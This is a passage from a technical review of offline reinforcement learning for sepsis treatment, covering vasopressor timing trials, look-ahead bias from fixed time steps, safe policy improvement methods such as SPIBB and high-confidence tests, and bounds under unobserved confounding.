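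Earlier vasopressin improved neither survival nor recovery in a study of 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). The study is almost certainly VASSPR, because the number of hospitals and the comparison both match.

The trial was probably large enough to detect an effect as big as the one in OVISS. Peltan and colleagues calculated that 2,050 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a drop in mortality from 33% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. Ignoring differences between hospitals, 3,959 patients would give them the same chance of detecting a drop of about 3.9 points. They expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold, and 40% of those to die. An odds ratio of 0.81 in that group would lower overall mortality by about 3.5 points, and the trial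 would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting that.

VASSPR did not test the OVISS policy itself, which also takes account of lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. But the two strategies it compared were further apart than the policy and doctors, whose typical starting doses are 0.20 and 0.37 respectively. As with ARISE FLUIDS and the AI Clinician, a large benefit would have to come from matching treatment to individual patients. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions, and VASSPR strengthens the case for that caution.

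### When the effect comes before the cause

The AI Clinician's four-hour steps could hide a collapse in blood pressure that a doctor treated within the same step. Shorter steps make this less likely, but the order of events inside a step matters as much as its length. Consider an invented patient whose afternoon goes like this:

| Time | Event | Mean blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 12:30 | Stable | 75 |
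| 12:30 | Pressure collapses | 50 |
| 12:40 | Doctor starts a vasopressor | 50 |
| 13:30 to 16:00 | Pressure recovers | 72 |

Suppose a researcher summarises noon to four o'clock in one step. The average blood pressure is about 67, which is adequate, and the recorded action is to start a vasopressor. The program then learns from an average that the vasopressor helped to raise. A doctor who consults the policy at noon does not have the three o'clock readings, so the policy must use a different kind of information from what it was trained on. Researchers call this fault *look-ahead bias*.

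The usual remedy is to describe the patient by the readings from the previous time step. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), Frost, Vaidya and Harris point out that this creates the opposite problem. In the example, the program's data now show a patient with a steady pressure of 75 who gets a vasopressor and whose pressure then falls, so the drug appears to have caused the collapse that prompted its use.

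To find out how common this is, Frost and colleagues examined the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips. They looked for high blood sugar followed by an increase in insulin, and low blood sugar followed by a decrease or a stop. Dividing the records into fixed time steps reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs. The problem was common even with one-hour steps and grew with longer ones.

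The figure follows from the response time. Doctors and nurses typically raised the insulin 14 minutes after the high reading. If the reading comes at a random moment in the hour, the chance that the response falls in the same one-hour step is 1 − 14/60, or 77%. With four-hour steps, the chance is 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar and merged separate dose changes into one.

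OVISS may have a version of this fault. Kalimouttou and colleagues averaged repeated measurements within each hour, and their main article does not say whether they used only readings from before the decision. Vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, so if the average includes the minutes after vasopressin was started, it will appear to have been started at a lower norepinephrine dose than it was.

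### A simulated trial in which the evaluation failed

Frost and colleagues then measured how much fixed steps harm a learned policy. They used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, which American regulators accept in place of animal studies before human trials.

Frost and colleagues first trained a program to adjust insulin competently but imperfectly, as a stand-in for a clinician. It made decisions at irregular intervals, from ten minutes to two hours apart. They recorded these decisions and prepared four versions of the records. One kept the original timing, one treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and the other two averaged everything over two-hour or four-hour periods. They trained three kinds of offline learning program on each version and tested the resulting policies on simulated patients not used in training.

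Two of the three programs clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from records with the original timing. The third only imitates past decisions, so it had little chance to improve on them. When they learned from records in four-hour steps, all three did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than they had with the original timing.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem. It was reasonably accurate on the records with the original timing, but on the averaged records it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's for policies that matched the clinician or did worse. The same estimator ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens' simulator, where the records had no such distortion. Here the evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it repeated the same mistakes. A hospital with only four-hour records would have seen a large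 predicted improvement and could have started a trial of a harmful policy.

The damage may differ in size in sepsis. The simulated clinician never waited more than two hours between decisions, so every four-hour step merged several of them. The waiting times were also random, whereas real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse. Frost and colleagues tested only programs that learn without building a model of the patient, not methods like the AI Clinician's. But doctors adjust vasopressors at least as often as insulin, and the drugs act faster, so there is little reason to expect four-hour steps to be harmless in septic shock.

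This fault could affect most studies in the field. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had resampled their records into fixed time steps. Only one explicitly modelled irregular gaps between decisions. Of the 50 studies, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

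### Shorter steps and earlier patients

Shorter steps may reduce the distortion that long steps cause in the records, but they don't restore the order of events within a step. Sun and Tang compared step lengths for sepsis and found that the best length depended on how they trained the policies. The best and most stable results overall came from one-hour and two-hour steps in one of their two training setups. These results are estimates from past records, and such estimates become less precise as the number of steps per stay grows.

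Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original times instead, which requires only a small change to the learning formula. A method with fixed steps discounts the next state's value by γ every time, but with the original times the discount is γ^Δt, where Δt is the time until the next decision. The learned policy can then reflect that the next chance to correct a dose may be ten minutes or two hours away.

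Even with accurate timing, researchers would not know whether a policy works earlier in a patient's illness. Much of the treatment for septic shock starts in the emergency department, but the AI Clinician was trained on intensive care data. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the AI Clinician as a test case to examine whether emergency department data are adequate for such a model. The team included researchers who had worked on the AI Clinician and OVISS.

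The AI Clinician would probably be unreliable for newly arrived patients. It needs laboratory results, among other data, to classify a patient, and someone who arrived half an hour ago may not have any yet. If the program fills the gaps with typical values, it may put a rapidly worsening patient in the same state as a stable one. The intensive care records also leave out people who recovered or died before reaching intensive care, so they contain little evidence about how different treatment would have affected those patients.

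## What can be guaranteed about doing no worse than present practice?

Records rarely show which policy is best, so some researchers instead look for methods that depart from present practice only where the records give good evidence that the change will do no harm. This is usually called *safe policy improvement*. Some methods test a finished policy on fresh records before anyone adopts it, and others restrict the changes a learning program can make. Both kinds come with mathematical proofs, but in intensive care the proofs usually require far more patients than exist.

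### The definition

The formal definition usually allows a small loss relative to the baseline. A method is safe if the policy π it produces satisfies

Pr[V(π) ≥ V(π₀) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ.

V(π) and V(π₀) are the true values of the new policy and the baseline. The margin ζ (zeta) is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate, and δ is the chance it accepts of a larger loss. Pr is a probability over possible records, since a different sample of patients might have produced a different policy.

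These guarantees allow a policy to do worse than present practice by a margin ζ, which is easy to overlook. If value means the share of patients who survive and ζ is 0.02, a policy can cause 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients and still count as safe. Some published guarantees hold only for a very large ζ, so readers need to know its value to judge what "safe" means.

### Testing a policy before adopting it

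Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out a procedure that works much like an exam:

1. Put one-fifth of the recorded cases in a training set and set the rest aside as a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy that seems likely to pass.
3. Estimate the candidate's value on the test set by importance sampling, and compute a lower bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
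4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's value. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the baseline.

Because only one candidate sits the test, its score does not suffer from the inflation that comes from picking the best of many.

The simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent outcomes all lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is no lower than

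estimate − R √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For outcomes between 0 and 1, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.02, this gives n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 3,745 cases. Importance sampling requires many more. If some weights reach 10, the weighted outcomes range from 0 to 10, and because n grows with the square of R, the hospital needs about 374,500 cases. Even then, a policy whose true gain is exactly 0.02 would pass only about half the time, because its estimate is about as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Raising its chance of passing to 95% takes up to four times as many cases.

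An employment office that makes one decision per person could meet such a test. If every option it considers went to at least one in five similar job seekers, no weight exceeds 5 and about 94,000 cases are enough. In sepsis treatment, if doctors match a policy half the time at each of 18 steps, a full match has a weight of 262,144, and the test would need about 257 trillion patients by the same formula.

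Thomas and colleagues therefore use a sharper bound, which depends on how much the weighted outcomes actually vary. They also cap the largest weighted outcomes, which can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. A t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the records) need even fewer cases, but their error rates are only approximately right.

In the invented hospital, the drug helps both severe and mild cases, and giving it to everyone would raise survival from 75.3% to 77.5%. Suppose the records include severity and all 1,000 are available for the test. Mild patients who got the drug have a weight of 5, so Hoeffding's margin is 19 percentage points and the lower bound on survival under the new policy is 58%. Because this is below the present 75.3%, the hospital keeps its present practice, although the new policy would save 22 more patients per thousand. Certifying the improvement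 would take about 77,000 test patients with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 12,000 with a t-test.

Thomas and colleagues tested their procedure on easier problems, two simulated tasks and a marketing problem built from a large company's data. It wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of runs, although δ allowed 5%. On one task, considering only candidates that moved part of the way from the old policy to the new one reduced the number of recorded attempts needed with the sharper bound from 900 to 400.

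A hospital that repeats the procedure as new records arrive risks approving a worse policy each time. The 2015 paper said the chance of this ever happening was at most 2δ, regardless of the number of repetitions. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k repetitions. With δ at 0.05, twelve monthly updates raise the limit from 5% to 60%. Keeping it at 5% for the whole year would require a δ of about 0.004 for each update and, by Hoeffding's inequality, 83% more cases per update.

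### Copying the baseline where records are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, build the caution into the learning itself. Their algorithm, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count how often decision-makers took each action in each situation.
2. Mark every combination with a count below a threshold N.
3. Copy the baseline's probability for each marked action.
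4. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated future reward.
5. Re-estimate the future rewards under this new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the records contain 100 patients in the same state of shock, and the threshold is 20:

| Action | Patients | Doctors' policy | Estimated value | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
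| More fluid | 60 | 60% | 50 | 0% |
| Vasopressor | 35 | 35% | 58 | 95% |
| Both | 5 | 5% | 80 | 5% |

An ordinary learning program would give both treatments to everyone, based on five patients. SPIBB leaves that option at 5% and moves the fluid patients to the vasopressor, for which there is more evidence. The estimated value rises from 54.3 to 59.1. With a threshold of 40 patients, only fluid has enough, so the vasopressor stays at 35%, both treatments together stay at 5%, and fluid gets the remaining 60%, which is what doctors already do.

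SPIBB would still give both treatments to 5% of patients if the combination's estimated value were 20 instead of 80. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can reduce the use of a marked action but never increase it. In this example, the variant would stop giving the combination. It has no proof of safety, but it was safer than the original in most of their experiments.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) presents a later version that replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on the total shift in probability between actions. Shifts involving poorly known actions count more toward the limit. In the example, if uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count, the same limit allows about twice as many patients to be moved from fluid to the vasopressor as from fluid to both treatments.

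Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a small simulated maze, generating 100,000 datasets and learning a policy from each. Ordinary learning beat the baseline policy on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. With a suitable threshold, even the worst 1% of SPIBB's runs did at least as well as the baseline.

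#### How much the proof promises

The proof gives a value for the margin:

ζ = (4Vₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − predicted gain,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible total reward, and the predicted gain is the improvement according to the model fitted to the records. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of about 5 to 20 in their experiments.

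The AI Clinician's setup has 750 states, 25 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of ±100. With a threshold of 10 and δ at 0.05, the first term is about 413,000 points, but the best and worst policies can differ by at most 200 points, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing that term to 5 points, or 2.5 percentage points of mortality, would require a threshold N of about 68 billion. The AI Clinician's training data contained about 13 steps per combination of state and action.

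The simulations suggest that SPIBB is still a sensible method at such thresholds. But the evidence for its safety there is experimental and comes from mazes and similar problems in which researchers can check the true result.

### A test on sepsis records

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, applied the budget version to 20,954 intensive care patients, using the AI Clinician's states, doses and survival reward. They added a second goal, with a penalty of 10 points for any treatment that doctors had chosen fewer than 10 times in that state. The learned policy had to be no worse than the doctors on either goal, according to the fitted model, whatever weight the user gave to each. These are their doubly robust estimates, with death rates worked out from the survival scores by ignoring discounting:

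| Policy | Survival score | Implied death rate | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.78 | 17.6% | 13.58 |
| Survival only, no safeguards | 97.68 | 1.2% | 27.64 |
| Survival only, with safeguards | 66.11 | 16.9% | 13.42 |
| Both goals, with safeguards | 86.77 | 6.6% | 2.53 |

Without safeguards, the program appeared to prevent nearly all deaths, and it chose rare treatments twice as often as doctors did. With safeguards, the apparent gain shrank to 1.33 points, not much more than the variation of about 0.9 points between random splits of the data.

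The policy in the last row met both requirements, but it is still estimated to prevent more than 60% of deaths, which is not believable. The safeguards limit departures from practice and rule out losses that the fitted model predicts, but they do not correct a model that is wrong about who survives. Satija and colleagues caution that their results do not make the policies ready for intensive care.

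The recommended doses were less extreme with the safeguards. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often chose no vasopressor. The policy without safeguards recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, while the safeguarded policy with both goals did so in 93.

Deleting rare treatments from the data was not enough for ordinary learning to match the doctors. When Satija and colleagues removed every combination that occurred fewer than 100 times and ran ordinary learning on the rest, the estimated survival score was 11.26, compared with 65.95 for the doctors on the same test.

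### Pessimistic learning methods

Many medical studies use methods that discourage unfamiliar actions but don't guarantee that the resulting rule does no worse than present practice. For example, Sun and Tang used batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) for sepsis. BCQ estimates how likely doctors are to choose each action in each state, rules out any action below a chosen probability, and picks the remaining action it estimates to be best.

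BCQ's safeguard depends on how common an action is, whereas SPIBB's depends on how many times it occurred. In the shock example, a 4% cut-off would allow the combined treatment, and BCQ would then recommend it for everyone based on five patients. BCQ also applies its safeguard one step at a time, so a policy can make a series of individually plausible choices that almost no patient received in full. Sun and Tang trained all their policies with BCQ, and many still had very small effective sample sizes.

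Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses a penalty instead of a cut-off. During training, it lowers the estimated reward of actions that look attractive but are rare in the records, because the program would otherwise tend to pick the actions it overrates most. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too weak, the program still picks overrated treatments, and if it is too strong, the program largely imitates the doctors.

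BCQ and CQL, as researchers usually apply them, don't guarantee at 95% confidence that a particular policy is no worse than present practice. Proofs exist for pessimistic methods, but Steier points out that they depend on how well the records cover the states the new policy would lead to. Where coverage is poor, the guarantee can be vacuous. Steier advises measuring coverage first and holding off on deployment if it is too low. Researchers can also apply the test by Thomas and colleagues to a BCQ or CQL policy, since it works for policies from any source.

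### What recent work has improved

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents what is probably the most useful recent advance for human decisions. Its method applies to a single choice between two options, such as whether to offer a training course. The method finds a set of policies that all perform nearly as well as the best one. When these policies give different answers for a person, it can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. The combined policy then has to pass a test on separate records.

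Abstaining makes the test easier to pass because people whom the new policy treats as the baseline would add neither value nor noise to the difference between the two. Sawarni and colleagues try several levels of willingness to abstain and tighten each test to account for the number of attempts. In more than 2,000 simulated runs on synthetic data, the error rate stayed within the permitted 5%. With at least 1,000 cases, the method found improvements more often than the 2015 procedure did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, testing the best-looking policy worked better. The proofs assume overlap and no confounding.

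*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) shows how to reduce the data SPIBB needs for sequences of decisions. If two situations are known to follow the same probabilities, the method pools their counts. It can also discard actions that could not be optimal under any probabilities. On some benchmark games, these changes gave the same performance with about a hundredth of the data.

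Doctors seldom know that two kinds of patient respond identically, so the saving may not carry over to medicine. Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one bad estimate affects every situation that shares it, and some of the worst runs were worse than with ordinary SPIBB. They stayed within the guarantee, but it allowed large losses. In a taxi-driving game, the permitted loss was about 2,895 points, while a successful trip in the standard version earns 20.

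*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that SPIBB is only as safe as the baseline it falls back on. This matters in sepsis because a program that copies the doctors also copies the actions that Festor and colleagues classed as hazardous.

Galesloot and colleagues add a *shield*. The user lists bad states to avoid and good states to reach. The method uses the records to compute a range for each transition probability, and uses those ranges to compute the worst-case chance that a patient reaches a good state without passing through a bad one. It forbids actions for which that chance is too low and runs SPIBB on the rest. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case results, especially with little data.

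The user must know which states are dangerous and which transitions are possible. The ranges are also wide in small datasets. With the formula used, 100 cases give an estimate of a single probability only to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, and ranges that cover a whole model at once must be wider still.

### What every guarantee takes for granted

All these proofs address errors due to chance. They assume that the records contain every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and a guarantee can fail completely if any such fact is missing.

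If the invented hospital's records omit severity, a policy that increases deaths can pass the test. Half the patients got the drug, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimated survival rate if nobody gets the drug is 83.6%. With 1,000 test records, Hoeffding's margin is 7.7 percentage points, which puts the lower bound at 75.9%. That is above the present rate of 75.3%, so withholding the drug passes at 95% confidence. SPIBB would choose the same policy, because each action has 500 cases. Even with severity on file, the hospital could not certify the policy that does save lives. Some methods allow for a limited amount of hidden influence, but their bounds are wider.

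The guarantee also covers only the outcomes in the reward. A hospital can test several outcomes at once, as Satija and colleagues do, but to keep the overall error rate at δ it has to divide δ among the tests, which makes each one harder to pass.

Finally, future patients have to resemble past ones. Thomas and colleagues state that their guarantees are only approximate if the problem changes over time. New drugs, a different mix of patients or improvements in present practice can invalidate a guarantee. Staff may also follow only some of the recommendations, in which case the policy in use is not the one that passed the test.

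### The price of caution

Cautious methods often change very little. For example, the loop diuretic policy that Lee and colleagues tested left the decision to doctors in most patient states, and its estimated benefit was small. The records may not support larger changes.

The formal definition covers the harm a new policy might do but not the harm of keeping an inferior one. A hospital can make it easier for a better policy to pass the test by accepting more risk of adopting a worse one. Raising δ from 5% to 20% cuts the number of cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires by 46%. The extra risk may be reasonable if the change is easy to reverse, but it is hard to justify otherwise. A promising policy that fails the test may still deserve a randomised trial, because failing does not mean that the policy is worse than present practice.

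## What if decision-makers knew things that were never recorded?

A doctor may start treatment early because a patient looks grey and confused, without recording how the patient looked. If patients who look that way also die more often, the records are confounded, and the guarantees of safe policy improvement can fail. Researchers can't solve this by collecting more records of the same kind because, as in the invented hospital without a severity column, a helpful drug and a harmful one can produce identical records. But they can assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts influenced the decisions, and work out how good or bad a policy could be within that limit.

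Some conclusions need no assumption about hidden facts. Suppose a hospital treated 100 of 200 similar patients and 80 of the 100 survived. If it had treated all 200, between 80 and 180 of them (40% to 90%) would have survived, because the other 100 might all have died or all have lived. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They are too wide to show which of two treatments is better.

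### A limit on hidden influence

The *marginal sensitivity model* narrows the range by limiting how far the true chance of treatment can differ from the recorded one. Let e(x) be the share of patients with recorded facts x who got the treatment, and e(x, u) the true chance for a patient who also has the unrecorded facts u. The model compares their odds, where the odds are the chance of treatment divided by the chance of no treatment:

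1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

If the sensitivity parameter Γ is 1, unrecorded facts did not influence the decisions. If it is 2, they could have at most doubled or halved the odds of treatment. The model does not limit how strongly these facts affect survival.

In the example, the recorded chance of treatment is 0.5, so the odds are 1. With Γ at 2, the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true chance lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Importance sampling weights each treated patient by one divided by that chance, so the weight is between 1.5 and 3 instead of 2.

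The survival rate is lowest if every survivor has a weight of 1.5 and every patient who died has a weight of 3:

(80 × 1.5) / (80 × 1.5 + 20 × 3) = 120 / 180 = 66.7%.

Swapping the weights gives 240 / 270, or 88.9%. The records alone would have suggested 80%.

This range is slightly too wide. The 100 treated patients represent all 200, so their weights should add up to 200, but the weights that give 66.7% add up to only 180. Requiring the correct total narrows the range to 70% to 85%. Statisticians call bounds *sharp* when they are as narrow as the assumptions allow.

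The same calculation would have protected the invented hospital if the analyst had assumed a large enough Γ. Without the severity column, withholding the drug from everyone seems to cut the death rate from 24.7% to 16.4%. Under the simpler bounds, the death rate without the drug could exceed 24.7% once Γ is above about 1.7. The hospital's true Γ is 4, because doctors gave the drug to severe patients at odds of 4 to 1 when the recorded odds were even. At that value, the death rate without the drug could be anywhere from 5% to 44%, so a cautious analyst would keep present practice. Giving the drug to everyone is the best policy, but the analyst could not justify that either, because the death rate under it could be anywhere from 11% to 66%.

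### The best worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn these ranges into a way to choose a policy:

1. Estimate the recorded chance of each treatment for each patient.
2. Use Γ to calculate the lowest and highest weight each patient could have.
3. For each candidate policy, find the weights within those limits that make it look worst compared with the baseline.
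4. Choose the candidate whose worst case is best.

In symbols, the method picks the policy π that maximises

min over W of [V̂(π; W) − V̂(π₀; W)],

where W stands for all the weights that Γ allows. Both policies face the same weights, which is less pessimistic than comparing the worst case for one with the best case for the other. The baseline π₀ is itself a candidate, with a gain of exactly zero, so the method keeps it unless another policy gains even in its worst case.

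*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves that if the policy can take any form, the best robust choice keeps the baseline decision for each patient whose range of possible treatment effects includes zero.

Kallus and Zhou prove that their chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The proof requires Γ to be large enough and every treatment to have some minimum chance of being chosen, whatever the hidden facts. Their bounds are wider than necessary, which can make the method too cautious. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses sharp bounds and reports better policies than Kallus and Zhou's in simulations with strong confounding.

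In this method, the baseline must be a rule based on recorded facts, such as treating nobody or following a guideline. Doctors who use unrecorded facts are not following such a rule. In the invented hospital, treating a random half of the patients would match the recorded chance of treatment, but 25.75% would die, compared with 24.7% under the doctors. A policy could therefore do better than this imitation of the doctors and still do worse than the doctors themselves. Comparing the policy's worst case with the doctors' actual outcomes avoids this problem.

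### Two tests against trial data

Kallus and Zhou first used the International Stroke Trial, in which 7,233 patients had received aspirin alone or with a high dose of heparin, which prevents clots. On a combined score of deaths, strokes and side effects, adding heparin was harmful on average. To create confounding, they removed the tenth of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the tenth of aspirin-only patients with the best. They learned policies from the distorted data and tested them on other patients from the trial.

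With Γ close to 1, the method did about as well as ordinary weighting. With larger values, it improved on giving everyone aspirin alone. Between about 1.35 and 1.65, it recommended heparin for 1% to 20% of patients, who tended to have a higher predicted risk of death. Above about 2.5, it recommended heparin for almost no patients, and any remaining gain came from five or six people.

Kallus and Zhou's other test used data with real confounding. The Women's Health Initiative studied hormone therapy after menopause in both a randomised trial and an observational study. Women on hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease in the observational study, but hormones raised the risk in the trial, and researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the trial.

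The outcome was partly artificial. It was each woman's systolic blood pressure, minus a fixed bonus if she had received hormones, to represent the therapy's other benefits. With a bonus of 0.93, policies from ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust method treated nobody and avoided the harm that ordinary methods caused. With a large bonus, nearly everyone should have received hormones, and the ordinary methods did better because the robust one treated too few women. The test is good evidence that the method can prevent harm from real confounding, but it can't show how much hormone therapy policies would improve women's health.

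### Many decisions in a row

The weights for a sequence of decisions multiply, and so does the uncertainty about them. Suppose the recorded chance of treatment is 0.5 at every step, Γ is 2, and 80% of the patients whose care matched the policy throughout survived. The simpler bounds give:

| Decisions | Possible weight | Possible survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 66.7% to 88.9% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 9 | 50.0% to 94.1% |
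| 5 | 7.6 to 243 | 11.1% to 99.2% |
| 18 | 1,478 to 387 million | Below 0.01% to above 99.99% |

These ranges assume that hidden facts push every decision in the same direction. One lasting fact about a patient is enough to do this, as *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows with a treatment that does nothing. Half the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the other half have a bad outcome with or without treatment. Doctors treat patients with the trait slightly more often at each step, say 58.6% of the time against 41.4%. After 18 steps, 99.8% of the patients who were treated every time have the trait. Always treating therefore appears to succeed 99.8% of the time, although its true success rate is 50%. More data will not correct the estimate.

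Those percentages correspond to a Γ of 2 as Namkoong and colleagues define it. Their Γ compares two patients with identical records, whereas the marginal model's Γ compares one patient with the recorded average. The invented hospital has a Γ of 4 in the marginal model and 16 under their definition, so values from different papers are comparable only if the papers define Γ the same way.

Useful bounds are still possible if hidden facts affect only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that in sepsis this could be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and they assume that the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. An undiagnosed heart condition, for example, may delay the diagnosis of sepsis and also make death more likely.

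They tested this on a sepsis simulator with at most five decisions per patient. The policies they compared differed only in whether patients received antibiotics at the start, and in the simulator it was better to give them. With a true Γ of 2, ordinary evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. In data with a true Γ of 5, their bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's outcome by Γ, could no longer show this at an assumed Γ of 1.75.

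In a simulation of speech therapy for children with autism, ordinary evaluation rated the worse of two policies higher. The new bounds showed that confounding alone could explain that policy's apparent advantage.

The sepsis result shows that better mathematics can preserve a true conclusion, but not that antibiotic studies in real hospitals can withstand a Γ of 5.6. The researchers built the simulator so that only the first decision was confounded, whereas in intensive care a family's wish to limit treatment can affect every later dose. Namkoong and colleagues write that even two to five confounded decisions would need a different method, and that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps because too few patients' treatment matched the policy.

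### Where does Γ come from?

The records do not determine Γ. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that assuming any finite value is as untestable as assuming no confounding. They conclude that if nothing is known about the missing facts, no finite value of Γ is justified and there is no hope of a strictly safe improvement.

One way to choose a value for Γ is to hide each recorded factor in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone study, hiding most factors other than age multiplied the estimated odds by about 0.8 to 1.2. Kallus and Zhou suggest that someone who thinks no missing factor mattered as much as age should guard against values of Γ up to about 1.2. They also recommend calculating how badly a policy learned with one Γ could do if the true value were higher.

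Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, tried a similar approach in a sepsis simulator where 20% of patients had diabetes but the program had no data on which ones. The program uses one patient's recorded course to look for the treatment that would have been best for that patient in the worst case. Its sensitivity parameter limits how much the hidden condition can affect the course of the illness, not how much it can affect the doctors' decisions. They set the limit by hiding each vital sign in turn and using the largest effect.

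The resulting policies did better than the program predicted. On a scale where death scores −10 and discharge 10, they improved on the recorded care by an average of 7.4 points for patients with diabetes, where the program had predicted 3.4. For patients without diabetes, the average gain was 5.0 points, where it had predicted a loss of 0.5. But each average comes from only ten simulated patients, with a spread of 7 to 11 points. The recorded care was also easy to improve on, because the simulated doctor chose at random half the time.

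The method worked because diabetes affected simulated patients no more than the strongest vital sign did. A real hospital cannot check whether the same is true of factors it did not record. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hidden yet quantifiable* that no theorem connects a value based on recorded factors to the true strength of confounding, and that the two can differ by any amount.

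One proposal is to use a trial instead. For each value of Γ, the records give a range for the average treatment effect. If the trial's result is clearly outside that range, that value is too small. The smallest value that the trial does not rule out is a lower bound on the true Γ.

For coronary heart disease in the Women's Health Initiative, this lower bound was 1.22 when the data included women who had already taken hormones for up to 20 years. A Γ of 1.16 was enough to make the apparent benefit uncertain, so the trial showed that the records were too confounded to trust. Among women who had not used hormones before, the lower bound fell to 1.01, below the 1.02 needed to make the result uncertain. The time since a woman started hormones had been an important missing factor.

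The lower bound of 1.22 is slightly above the 1.2 that Kallus and Zhou thought worth guarding against in the same observational study. The two analyses use different outcomes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the comparison with recorded factors left little or no safety margin.

A trial cannot show that a chosen Γ is large enough. Hidden facts may strongly influence treatment but barely bias the estimated average effect, and confounding may be worse among patients the trial excluded. The test also assumes that treatment works equally well for similar patients in the trial and in the records. Negative controls have a similar limit, because Γ must be large enough to explain any false effect they reveal but may need to be larger.

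An upper limit on Γ therefore has to come from people who know how the decisions were made. That limit is a judgement, but so is the Γ of 1 that ordinary off-policy evaluation implicitly assumes. Researchers can at least report the Γ at which a policy stops beating the baseline, much as they would report an E-value for a single effect. They can then ask doctors whether unrecorded facts could have changed the odds of treatment that much.

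### Instruments, proxies and trials

Other methods replace the limit on hidden influence with a different assumption. An *instrumental variable*, such as which judge is on duty, changes decisions but is unrelated to the hidden facts and affects the outcome only through the decision. The basic method estimates the effect only for people whose decision the instrument changes, so it provides little information about patients whom every doctor would treat. It also assumes that the instrument never shifts anyone's decision in the opposite direction from the others. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) applies the idea to evaluating policies.

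*Proxies* are recorded facts that partly reflect a hidden one. Adjusting for a single inaccurate proxy may not be enough, as in the invented hospital, where charts put one patient in five in the wrong severity group. If two nurses had rated severity independently, and neither rating had influenced the doctor or the outcome, researchers could use the relationship between the ratings to correct for the errors in both. This requires proxies that carry enough information about everything that was hidden, which researchers cannot confirm from the data. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) addresses sequences of decisions where the records only partly show the patient's state.

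A hospital can also run a small trial, estimate the bias in its records by comparing their results with the trial's, and use that to correct the records-based estimates for patients outside the trial. De Bartolomeis and colleagues caution that such methods depend on knowing in advance what form the bias takes. For example, researchers may have to assume that it rises steadily with age.

### Facts that are missing only at the time of use

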